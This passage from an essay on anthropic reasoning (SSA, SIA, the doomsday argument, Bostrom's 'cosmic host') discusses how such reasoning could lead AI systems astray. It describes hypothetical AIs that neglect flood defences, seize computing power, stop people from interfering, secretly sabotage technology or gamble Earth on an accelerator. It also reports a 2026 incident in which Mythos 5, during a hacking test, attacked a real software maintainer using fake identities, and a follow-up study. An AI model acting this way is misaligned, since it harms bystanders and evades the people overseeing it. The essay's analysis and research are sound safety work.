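Suppose the ordinary chance of such a deer is 1 in 1,000, and that if none comes there will be 10 billion descendants. If the deer comes, Adam and Eve are the only people who will ever exist, so Adam was certain to be among the first two. If it doesn't, a randomly selected person has about a 2 in 10 billion chance of being among the first two. Under SSA, Adam should therefore believe that

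$$P(\text{deer} \mid \text{among the first two}) = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 2 \times 10^{-10}} \approx 0.9999998$$

Bostrom's own prior probability for the deer, 1 in 10,000, gives a posterior probability of about 0.999998. Under SIA, a prior of 1 in 1,000 stays the same, because both possible worlds contain exactly two people in Adam and Eve's position.

Bostrom argues that SSA doesn't imply that Adam can summon deer, though he seems to have gained that power. His resolution is only a sign that a deer will come, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain without causing it. We know that billions of people came after the first two, so if Adam had tried this, almost certainly no deer would have appeared. Adam doesn't know about those people, so he reaches a false conclusion even though he reasons correctly from what he knows.

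Bostrom doesn't think this refutes SSA, because any way of reasoning with probabilities will mislead some people in unusual positions. If ninety out of a hundred prisoners are in blue cells and everyone bets that their own cell is blue, ten people lose, but betting on blue was still good advice. That defence is less reassuring when the one misled is in charge of everyone else. The first AI to control a civilisation's future might be in a position nearly as unusual as Adam's, with few observers before it and enormous numbers after it.

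### Pledges instead of precautions

People might be able to carry out Bostrom's next case. In 2100, an all-powerful and very stable world government, UN++, learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements. Astronomers give each burst a 90% chance of happening. The government resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some factor $m$. Under SSA, people in 2100 would be surprisingly early humans if the bursts happened, so they should expect the bursts not to happen.

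If $m$ is 1,000, the probability of any one burst falls from 90% to about 0.9%. With ten bursts on the list, the government should be about 91% confident that it will escape all of them. The astronomers' odds give a 35% chance that all ten will happen, in which case the government would have to multiply humanity by $10^{30}$.

Evidential decision theory recommends the plan if the bursts would be bad enough, because adopting it is evidence that they are less likely to happen. Causal decision theory normally rejects it, because a resolution on Earth has no effect on distant stars. Bostrom adds that anyone who accepts SSA should think it astronomically unlikely that such a government will ever exist and carry out the plan. But this would be less reassuring to a government or an AI that already had the necessary power.

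*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) gives a simpler version. You are the only person in the world, wearing a red jacket. A boulder is rolling towards a puppy you can't reach, and there is a button beside you that creates a trillion people in blue jackets. If you commit to pressing the button unless the boulder swerves, SSA makes you nearly certain that it will. An agent that combines SSA with evidential decision theory would even pay for access to the button.

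These cases are about people, but they suggest how an AI's reasoning might harm humans. An AI responsible for a city's flood defences could pledge to create a trillion new minds if the city floods, and then spend the money for the defences on something else. It could create the minds by copying software instead of building space colonies, provided the copies belonged to its reference class. Because the pledge works only if the AI is certain to keep it, the AI would also have reason to acquire a lot of computing power and stop people from interfering. If the flood came anyway, the residents would have no defences, and the AI would be keeping its promise with resources they needed. An AI that followed causal decision theory wouldn't make the pledge, but if somebody else had made it, SSA would still lead the AI to neglect the defences.

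### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter originated and the philosopher John Leslie developed, applies SSA to the whole human species. Bostrom compares two hypotheses, that there will be 200 billion humans in total and that there will be 200 trillion. About 60 billion have lived so far. Suppose that after considering asteroids, nuclear war and other threats, you give the smaller total a probability of only 5%. A randomly selected human is a thousand times as likely to be the 60 billionth if there are 200 billion humans as if there are 200 trillion, so the probability of the smaller total becomes

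$$\frac{0.05 \times 1{,}000}{0.05 \times 1{,}000 + 0.95} \approx 98\%$$

Strictly speaking, the argument favours a small number of future people, who could be spread over a long time. Bostrom also thinks it fails if there are many alien civilisations, because a larger human species makes it more likely that a random observer is human.

An AI that used the argument would have to decide whether to count humans, AIs or both. In Richard Gott's version, as Bostrom describes it, you have a 5% chance of being among the first 5% of observers, so there is a 95% chance that the final total will be less than 20 times the number so far. Suppose an AI counts only AIs, and the number that have ever run doubles each year. It would think the series of AIs had a 50% chance of ending within a year and a 95% chance of ending within about four years and four months. If the series hadn't ended a year later, a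 new AI would make the same forecast.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) argues that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, as long as the class is large enough for the question. In the paper's example, Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about countries' populations. Taking her birthplace into account raises the probability that Wales has more people than the United States from 1/2 to 3/4. If she compares herself with everyone in the United Kingdom and North America instead, she learns about different proportions, but the two results don't conflict. An AI that counted only AIs in its reference class could still make a serious mistake if it treated the end of AIs as the end of humanity.

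People in online discussions have worried about what an AI that accepted the doomsday argument would do. If it mainly wanted to survive, it might attack other AIs, or the humans who build them, to keep them from using up the few remaining places in the series of observers. If it wanted to protect humanity, it might impose lockdowns, search obsessively for hidden pathogens or secretly sabotage new technology. It might also hide its reasons, because people who didn't count AIs as observers wouldn't share its alarm.

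The form of the error would depend on the AI's decision theory. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% on the ordinary evidence, and a drastic lockdown would prevent half of the possible disasters. The lockdown would then save an expected 200 million of the 8 billion people now alive. An AI that followed causal decision theory and was 98% sure that a disaster was coming would expect the lockdown to save 3.9 billion, so it would go ahead even if the lockdown itself killed a billion people.

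An AI that followed evidential decision theory would apply the doomsday argument again, supposing it had imposed the lockdown. With the lockdown, the ordinary risk would be 2.5%, which the argument raises to about 96%, so the lockdown would be worth only about 150 million lives. The AI would do much better by guaranteeing that no more than 200 billion humans would ever live, even if the species survived. Being the 60 billionth human would then be no evidence for extinction, and the risk would return to 5%. The AI might therefore limit births or forbid people to settle in space to escape a danger that came mostly from its own reasoning.

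### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA cancels the doomsday argument. It makes the larger total a thousand times more likely because more observers would exist, and this exactly offsets the argument's thousandfold shift towards the smaller total. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, think SIA has other consequences that are too implausible to accept. In their example, physicists have two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well. T1 implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies a trillion times more. A simple experiment would settle the question, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother, because the philosopher's existence alone already makes T2 about a trillion times more likely than T1.

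Ken Olum, who defends SIA, accepted that the philosopher would be right if the two theories were equally likely to begin with. But he suggested that they may not be, because a theory may be less likely the larger the universe it proposes. Bostrom and Ćirković reply with two theories that propose universes of the same size, one with a trillion times more observers than the other. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 on the crowded universe, and loses when an experiment favors the other theory. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, so the philosopher still thinks the crowded universe is a million times more likely and accepts a second bet.

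An AI could make the same mistake with more at stake. Suppose a new particle accelerator is safe if T2 is true but will destroy the Earth if T1 is true. Waiting for the physicists' experiment would result in one death. Under SIA, the AI thinks there is one chance in a trillion that T1 is true, so the expected loss from switching the accelerator on at once is 0.008 lives. Since this is less than the one life lost by waiting, the AI switches it on.

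Carlsmith suggests that nobody should be completely certain of any theory in this area. If the AI gave SSA a 10% chance of being the right rule, and SSA left the two theories at even odds, a simple average would give T1 a probability of about 5%. The expected loss would then be 400 million lives, and the AI would wait. Carlsmith warns that the right way to combine the rules may be more complicated, but even this crude average would prevent the worst result.

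Bostrom and Ćirković reject both SIA and the doomsday argument by letting an observer's reference class change with what they know. Carlsmith objects that this looks like redrawing the class to get the desired answers, and prefers SIA despite the presumptuous philosopher objection. SSA can be just as presumptuous. If we knew that we were at the centre of the universe, and two theories disagreed about how many observers lived elsewhere, SSA would strongly favour the theory with fewer observers without any experiment. *The unpresumptuous philosopher* similarly argues that neither side can accuse the other of overconfidence. SSA also favours worlds where you are alone, because if other people exist in the reference class, you might have been any of them. Carlsmith calculates that SSA therefore makes solipsism more than 100 billion times more likely than it was before. An AI that followed SSA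 could come to doubt that the people around it exist, even if it never suspected that it was in a simulation.

SIA doesn't remove every reason to fear doom either. It favours a universe in which many civilisations reach our stage, but we see no sign of them in space. Carlsmith notes that this combination makes it more likely that civilisations usually destroy themselves, or otherwise fail to spread, soon after reaching our stage. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), an astronomy paper, uses similar reasoning to tentatively support a model in which destructive "infections" reduce the number of civilisations. It acknowledges that treating the failure to detect something as evidence for it may seem strange.

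### What should all of us do?

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) tries to avoid choosing between SSA and SIA. He replaces the question "who am I?" with "what should all of us who face this choice do?" An agent using anthropic decision theory keeps ordinary probabilities, such as one half for a fair coin, and chooses the policy that works out best when everyone whose decision is linked to its own follows it.

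Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two identical people in separate rooms. Each person can pay $x$ pounds for a ticket that pays £1 on tails. The copies reason identically, so either all of them buy or none do. An agent that adds up everyone's gains should buy if

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad x < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

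An agent that averages the gains counts the two winners on tails as one, so it should buy if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad x < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The first agent bets like someone who follows SIA, and the second like someone who follows SSA, but neither has to decide which copy it is likely to be.

| What the agent cares about | Highest price it will pay | Bets like a follower of |
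| --- | --- | --- |
| A cause, such as making paperclips | 2/3 | SIA |
| Everyone's total welfare | 2/3 | SIA |
| The average welfare of the copies | 1/2 | SSA |
| Itself, defined by physical continuity | 2/3 | SIA |
| Itself, defined by psychological continuity | 1/2 | SSA |

If the agent's average includes people outside the experiment, the price rises. With eight other people, it is about 64p, and with a very large population it approaches two-thirds of a pound. Armstrong points out that SSA has a similar problem, because its probabilities change with the reference class. In anthropic decision theory, the people the agent cares about take the place of the reference class.

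An agent's values can therefore determine the odds at which it bets, so whoever chooses an AI's values may also be choosing its odds. Two AIs that have the same evidence and agree about the coin will pay different prices for the same bet if one values total welfare and the other values average welfare.

The theory deals well with Adam and UN++. Their plans are not linked to the deer or the bursts, so the probability of the deer stays at 1 in 1,000 and that of each burst at 90%. The theory also explains the doomsday argument as a feature of certain values. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving and reaching 200 trillion people, and otherwise stops at 200 billion. An agent that cares about average welfare would value a ticket that pays £1 on a coin toss about 500 times as much as one that pays £1 if humanity survives, because a pound raises the average more in a small population.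 The agent would seem to fear extinction even though it thinks survival is exactly as likely as heads.

Anthropic decision theory is less helpful with the presumptuous philosopher. In Armstrong's treatment, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, but one who cares about everyone's total welfare still accepts enormous odds on the larger universe. Armstrong finds this reasonable because, if the larger universe is real, a vast number of philosophers win the same bet. But this reasoning would not make the people near the accelerator any safer. If T2 is true and there are a trillion AIs in this position, a trillion people die in total if the AIs wait, while if T1 is true, switching the accelerator on kills 8 billion. An AI that adds up welfare would switch it on despite thinking there was a 50% chance that this would destroy the Earth.

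Mixing parts of different theories can be worse. Carlsmith describes agents that use SIA's probabilities and then also count the gains of every copy, as evidential decision theory recommends. In the coin case, such an agent gives tails a probability of two-thirds, counts the winnings twice, and pays up to 80p. At that price, the copies together lose an average of 20p per toss.

Carlsmith's main objection to Armstrong is that betting is different from believing. If you think there is a 50% chance that your sandwich is poisoned, you may still refuse an even bet that pays only if it is, because you would then have little use for the money. Similarly, the price someone will pay for a ticket doesn't show how the coin landed, or whether the universe contains copies of them. Carlsmith considers these questions of fact, which Armstrong's theory doesn't answer.

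*Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* responds that such probabilities don't exist until someone specifies the agent's preferences, because it isn't clear who "I" refers to in "I would expect to see". A comment on *Anthropic probabilities answering different questions* counters that if physics allows copying, tiny copying events must be happening to us all the time, at frequencies that must be stable because the world looks stable.

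Armstrong doesn't claim to have found the ideal decision theory, and leaves open how agents that aren't identical should divide the gains from cooperating. An AI that only makes forecasts has a more basic problem, because people want a number from it. If they ask every copy in the coin case for the probability of tails and score each answer separately, the best answer over many tosses is two-thirds. If they count each toss once, the best answer is one half. The AI can't know which to report unless they tell it how they will use the answer.

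## The case for deferring to simulators and other powerful beings

Bostrom, who named anthropic capture, has since suggested that it may be right to give some weight to beings who may not exist, even though doing so seems to be where the AIs in the earlier examples go wrong. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft outline, he argues that a superintelligence devoted only to humanity could be selfish and unwise, and that we may have reason to build one that also respects the wishes of much more powerful beings.

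### The cosmic host

Bostrom calls these beings the cosmic host, meaning those whose preferences and agreements "dominate at the largest scale". That scale includes everything that exists, including any other universes. The host's members might be simulators, civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences or gods.

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, for three main reasons. If the simulation hypothesis is true, there is at least one simulator. If the universe is infinite or extremely large, it very likely contains civilisations far more advanced than ours. And some theories in physics imply that there are many universes. Any one of these would be enough, so doubts about the simulation argument weaken the case only somewhat. Someone who gave the simulation hypothesis a 20% chance, and a large enough universe an independent 60% chance, would put the chance of a host at 68%. SIA would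 raise it further. Even a superintelligence that humans build later could count as a member of the host.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics is a less straightforward case. Suppose a quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator will arise and run vast numbers of simulations. If only one outcome happens, someone who rejects SIA should put the chance of being simulated at about 50%. If both outcomes happen in different branches, nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, so the chance is close to 100%. But Bostrom notes that the expected amount of simulation is the same either way, so the higher probability may make no practical difference to an impartial agent.

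The host could influence us without controlling our part of the universe. For example, a distant civilisation could decide to treat humans in its own territory well only if it predicted that humans here would respect its wishes. Aliens may be too far away to reach us, and simulators may have reasons not to intervene, just as parents may hope their child will take over the family farm but wouldn't inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it.

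### Reasons to respect its norms

Bostrom suggests that members of the host may share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions. They might come to want similar things as they develop, reach agreements when they meet, or coordinate by predicting one another's choices. Even enemies can favour the same norm. For example, two countries at war may both wish that someone strong enough would force them to stop.

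We might have a prudential reason to follow these norms, because the host could help or harm us depending on what we do. This is close to the reasoning that captures an AI. Moral reasons could apply even if the host never rewarded or punished anyone. Moral truths might partly consist of such norms, or ordinary morality might tell us to defer to others in some situations. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. Guests should usually follow the rules of the house, and immigrants should obey even mildly harmful laws they had no part in making. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, the host probably knows them better than we do, since it knows more about nearly everything else.

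The comparison with fellow passengers works fairly well for civilisations that share a universe, but the one with guests and immigrants works less well for simulators, because guests and immigrants have usually chosen to come and can leave. People in a simulation never chose to enter it, and the simulator made both the simulation and everyone in it. Their relationship to the simulator is more like that of children to their parents, and adults aren't obliged to give their parents whatever they ask for.

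*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), by a religious transhumanist, welcomes Bostrom's paper as a step towards theism and argues that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists.

### How much humanity would give up

Bostrom concludes that we should try to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms, cooperates widely and doesn't push too hard for its own wishes. He objects to focusing exclusively on humans and other earthly beings, and to insisting that our norms prevail at any cost, but he never says how much humanity should give up. A good citizen may be allowed to use "a certain portion" of the resources it controls for its own purposes, but the host's norms would determine how much. Influence might depend on a civilisation's population, energy supply or power, and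 Bostrom thinks we shouldn't insist on the system that seems fairest to us.

In an earlier draft, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), Bostrom wrote that we may want our AI to be fond of its makers and take care of them later on, but that "a little might go a long way". He also wrote that our influence on the norms might be "quite modest".

How much people would lose depends on what they value. Bostrom thinks human values are quite satiable, because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Suppose a superintelligence could reach ten billion galaxies, kept one for humanity and used the rest as the host wished. People with satiable values would lose almost nothing, while those with linear values would lose all but one part in ten billion of what they could have had.

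Neither draft guarantees humanity even one galaxy. In the 2022 draft, Bostrom worries that the weak may suffer if the powerful have the most influence over norms. But he argues that norms protecting the weak could still develop, for instance because some powerful beings are altruistic, and he hopes that a modest amount of concern would be enough for all lesser beings. However, an AI that treated the host's norms as the final authority would have no reason to stop if it concluded that they left nothing for humans. To show why the host would welcome such an AI, Bostrom gives the extreme example of a superintelligence that would shut itself down if it thought the host preferred that, but people who had come to depend on it would suffer if it shut down. A superintelligence that has its own aims but cooperates with the host seems much safer for humans, and Bostrom thinks the host may welcome it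 too, since it could be a valuable trading partner.

The host's interests could also conflict with ours over how to develop AI. Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, which would understand and follow its norms better than we do, and may dislike delays that raise the risk that we never build it. It would probably mind a global moratorium more than a six-month safety pause by one leading developer. If delay adds little to that risk, the host may prefer that we solve alignment, because misaligned AIs might want far more resources than people do. But if misaligned AIs nearly all end up with the same goal, and already make up most of the host, they may prefer that we don't solve it.

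Bostrom hedges nearly all of this with "may" and "might", and says that the paper doesn't cover every relevant consideration. He also warns that a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong, and that game theory "may be morally suspect". In the 2022 draft he recommends saving a bumblebee that strays into your house, partly to cooperate with "the great unknown". He doesn't think this requires you to add up the value of all the bees you could save and devote your life to saving them. His deference is more like courtesy than like the calculation in which a tiny chance of $10^{20}$ good lives outweighs everyone alive, but an AI that maximises expected value would act on that calculation.

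### Five assumptions

The argument relies on a ladder of assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Advanced civilisations are rational in a way we would recognise.
2. Some of them can coordinate over enormous distances.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens far away.
4. Some of those preferences give us reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

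If each of the five assumptions had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%. Bostrom thinks even a small chance of cosmic cooperation working would justify "some investment", so 17% could support a little deference, but it is a weak basis for large sacrifices.

The first assumption may be the safest. The host includes only beings powerful enough to matter at the largest scale, and they presumably had to be good at planning to get there. This reasoning applies even if, as the astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues, evolution doesn't generally lead to humanlike intelligence. But such beings could be excellent planners and have nothing like morality.

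Distant civilisations would find it hard to coordinate. Even within our galaxy, a message could take tens of thousands of years to arrive, so they could hardly enforce a treaty and would have to rely mostly on predicting one another. Under one proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too. This works better the more alike the agents are, so it might achieve little among beings that evolved separately and think very differently.

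Many civilisations may also not want to influence anyone. They might hide from dangerous neighbours, refuse on principle to interfere, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. If most civilisations are like this, the few that do want influence can't claim to represent the rest.

Bostrom's guesses about the norms in 2022 were that we should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, cooperate, be humble and contribute resources to a common pool. Most of this is ordinary good behaviour, although contributing resources could compete with human needs.

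*Schelling Goodness and Shared Morality as a Goal* proposes a way to work out some norms by reasoning alone. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't communicate might both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it. Similarly, one can ask what a huge variety of civilisations would say about stealing if they were all trying to give the same answer. The essay argues that they would call it bad, because a complex civilisation can't function well if its parts keep stealing from one another, and there is no comparably simple argument that stealing is good.

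One commenter objects that this depends on features of human civilisation. People who program with AI agents often terminate an agent that is going wrong and take back its resources. A civilisation of agents that all served one superintelligence might do this constantly, conquer its neighbours and never think of stealing as a moral issue. Even if the essay is right about stealing, its norms are very general. They give reasons against an action but don't decide every case, and an AI couldn't use them to work out how many galaxies to leave for humans.

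### Norms and commands

Whether the host's preferences give us moral reasons depends partly on whether they are norms. The members of a group share a norm if they expect one another to follow it and can hold one another to it. If a rule exists only because a stronger party can enforce it with almost no effort, it is a command rather than a norm. It may be wise to obey a command, as it may be wise to obey an armed robber, but the power to enforce it doesn't give the stronger party moral authority.

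A simulator can switch off a simulated world, and nobody inside can do anything in return. They therefore have to do what a lone simulator wants unless something restrains it. In the 2022 draft, Bostrom compares our position to that of a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior manager. The worker has to obey the junior manager, but also has reason to consider what the senior manager wants. A simulator might be in a simulation too, or have to respect the norms of other members of the host. If it can't rule this out, it has some reason to treat the people in its simulation decently.

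An AI that wanted to respect the host's norms would then have to consider how simulators ought to behave, as well as what its own simulator wants. If those norms forbade harming people, and a simulator would reward the AI for harming them, deferring to the host would mean refusing the simulator. *Schelling Goodness and Shared Morality as a Goal* gives this view some support by arguing that most civilisations would think it bad to use threats to make others abandon their own values. It also distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing or following it, so an AI could believe that most civilisations disapproved of something and still put the people it served first.

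### Telling deference from capture

Anthropic capture isn't always a mistake. An AI that obeys simulators because it expects them to punish it otherwise is captured, even if they exist and obeying them is the right choice. An AI that defers for purely moral reasons isn't captured, because it would still defer if it were certain that nobody would reward or punish it. In principle, its developers could test this by giving it that certainty and seeing whether it still defers. But they might not be able to make a superintelligence certain of this, and moral deference could harm people just as much as capture.

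Looking at what the AI asks people to accept may be more useful. A general norm, such as keeping promises, makes sense for many possible hosts. A demand that people surrender territory to a particular alien species depends on a detailed guess about who the host is and what it wants. In the discussion of Schelling goodness, the essay's author warns against committing to one specific imagined alien mind, or harming oneself because the cosmos might want it.

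Bostrom also suggests that we could save resources until we hear from the host or know nearly as much as it does. An AI that used the host to justify an urgent and irreversible sacrifice would have to explain why it couldn't wait. It could answer that, as Bostrom notes, the host may already care about some of our decisions, especially whether we are creating something that will follow the host's norms later.

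The AI's evidence probably couldn't settle the matter. Suppose it compares two hypotheses, $H_1$, that the host wants people protected, and $H_2$, that it wants them to make a great sacrifice. After seeing some evidence $E$, the AI should hold the odds

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

So far, the only evidence is that the host has never spoken to us. If the host would be equally likely to stay silent under both hypotheses, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose one AI starts out thinking $H_1$ is ten times as likely as $H_2$, and another thinks the reverse. After a thousand years of silence, they will disagree exactly as much as before, even though both have updated correctly.

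A message from the sky would be evidence that somebody powerful exists, but it wouldn't show that the sender spoke for the host or was telling the truth. In a conversation about Bostrom's paper, Google's Gemini described a related danger it called the "False God Exploit", in which someone pretends to be the host to control an AI that defers to the host.

### Tests on language models

That conversation was part of an exploratory study of how language models respond to Bostrom's idea. In early 2026, *ECL Pilled Models Write Constitutions for ASI* reported the full results. Language models wrote the study's 30 scenarios, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. For each scenario, a model chose whether to put human welfare first, put reducing suffering first or follow the host's presumed wishes.

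The models answered first without special instructions and then after reading a "constitution", a document describing how a superintelligence should behave. The constitution began as a 37-clause document modelled on Anthropic's early published principles for its AI. Six simulated delegates proposed changes to each clause. According to *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, five delegates represented human ethical traditions and the sixth represented the host. A language model then combined their proposals into two versions, one giving the host a 10% chance of existing and the other 90%.

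Without a constitution, the models from different companies had different tendencies. Anthropic's Claude models mostly favoured human welfare, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly favoured reducing suffering. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, chose human welfare 53% of the time, reducing suffering 40% and the host 7%. Gemini 3 Pro chose the host most often of these, at 18%. The 90% constitution had very uneven effects:

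| Model | Change in how often it chose the host's wishes |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 percentage points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 |
| GPT-5.1 | Decreased |

Most models answered each scenario three times, giving 90 answers per condition. Gemini 3 Pro's shift is therefore about 15 answers, and Opus 4.6's is about three, which could easily be chance. Even with the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro ranked the host's wishes last in 53% of answers and first in 35%. With the 10% constitution, it chose them 15 percentage points less often than with no constitution.

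The results for models with publicly available weights were harder to interpret. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 responded inconsistently. The reasoning version of OLMo 3.1 moved about 30 points towards the host, but its answers to separate questions about decision theory were mostly confused, so it may not have understood the argument.

Believing in a host didn't always lead models to favour it. The 90% constitution also gave priority to preventing severe suffering. In one scenario, following the host meant keeping an engine running while trillions of simulated beings suffered, and this priority led several models to oppose the host's wishes. A version of Qwen3 argued that agents who accepted torture would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation.

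Gemini 3 Pro moved even further, by 25 points, with a constitution that didn't mention aliens, simulations or human welfare but told the model to choose policies that would work well if similar agents everywhere adopted them. The result suggests that a model could start deferring to the host because of how it makes decisions, even if nobody had told it about simulators. However, this constitution also left out the priority on preventing suffering, which may explain part of the change. Accepting the decision theory didn't always lead to deference. The 90% constitution moved Opus 4.5 towards evidential decision theory by 12 points on separate questions, but hardly changed how often the model sided with the host.

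These results come from models choosing between written answers to fictional dilemmas, so they may not predict what an AI would do with real power, particularly if it suspected it was being tested. The constitutions also appeared only in the prompt, and training a model on them might have a stronger effect. The project has since added simple games to check whether a constitution changes how models act towards one another.

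In long conversations, the models criticised the host more readily than they defended it. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated Bostrom's paper, the one instructed to be slightly more sympathetic had largely conceded by about the 24th turn, and both came to treat human oversight as non-negotiable. In a panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro was given the 10% constitution but insisted that the document was about 90% confident in the host. Claude and GPT corrected it by quoting the document. Gemini made the same mistake in a second run, and in one of the two runs it persisted for ten turns and accused the others of hallucinating "a more comfortable document". The error had stopped by late March 2026, and its cause remains unclear.

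## What present AI models do when they doubt that a situation is real

Present AI models suspect that people are testing them. This is the nearest thing anyone can observe to an AI bargaining with cosmic simulators, which present models don't do. A test is a small simulation in that people outside it invent the situation, watch what the model does, and may later reward or punish similar behaviour in training.

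A model that suspects a situation isn't real could become cautious because it thinks someone is watching, which is what the people who proposed anthropic capture as a restraint hoped for. It could also become careless because it thinks nobody real can get hurt, as the oracle did when it dismissed the farmer.

Suppose a model is considering a harmful shortcut that is worth $g$ to it. Let $t$ be its credence that the situation is a test, and $h$ the weight it gives to the harm, which counts only if the people are real. Let $m$ be the chance that the testers, if there are any, are judging its conduct and not just its skill, and $w$ the weight it gives to a bad verdict. A model that weighed all this up would take the shortcut when

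$$g > (1-t)\,h + t\,m\,w$$

A higher $t$ makes the model more careful if $mw$ is greater than $h$, and less careful if $mw$ is smaller. If $h$ is 10 and $w$ is 50, for example, suspicion makes the model more careful only when $m$ is above 20%. Nobody has shown that models calculate anything like this, but the inequality separates two beliefs that are easy to confuse. One is that the surroundings are fake, which implies that nobody would be hurt. The other is that someone is judging the model's conduct, which gives it a reason to behave.

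### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several of them could hack. It asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake accounts to pressure that person to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

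According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of the challenge and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

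The test was unusually permissive, as AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI later accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have attacked them because it carelessly assumed they were part of the exercise. In August, AISI said it didn't yet know how far the model had believed this.

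### Telling the model that its target was real

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with different information. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 had when it was about to submit the malicious code. In it, the model had called real people "personas", recording its guess as fact. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications. These included that the model was on the live internet, that the task had never mentioned the maintainer, that an attack would affect real people, and that it wouldn't help the model reach the flag.

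They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, with up to 50 turns per run. An AI system without internet access simulated the responses to everything the model did, so the model couldn't hurt anyone. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was against the rules and would harm a real person. But when left to continue the task, it went on with the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. The clarifications clearly didn't have a large effect, but 25 runs are too few to rule out a small one. A model that stopped 11% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of never stopping in 25 runs.

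This is evidence against the simplest version of the carelessness explanation. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought nobody real would get hurt, telling it otherwise should have stopped it. In the inequality, the clarifications lower $t$, which should make the harm count for more. Either the model gave the harm very little weight, or it didn't use what it knew while it was working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they can't confirm this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

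A direct order had much more effect than the facts did. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still worrying, but the edited notes were contradictory because they still listed the attack among the model's next steps. The model might also have given more weight to an order from the user than to a line in its own summary.

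Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, what the models said clearly differed from what they did in just three cases: Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

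### Reasons for calling people simulated

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. They identified 15 kinds of invalid justification across the models they tested. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the maintainer's project contained a file for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted bait, but many real programmers use such assistants. Another argument was circular: a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger.

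In 12% of answers, Mythos 5 said that timestamps from 2026 showed the environment was artificial, but the year really was 2026, and Anthropic had deployed the model that June. A model's training data stops before people start using it, so the true date can seem to be in the future. In about 1% of answers, it treated agreement between independent sources about the date as a sign of a very good simulation. Sources would be expected to agree in the real world, so if anything their agreement is evidence against a simulation. A model that counts both contradictions and consistency as signs of a simulation can't learn from experience that its world is real.

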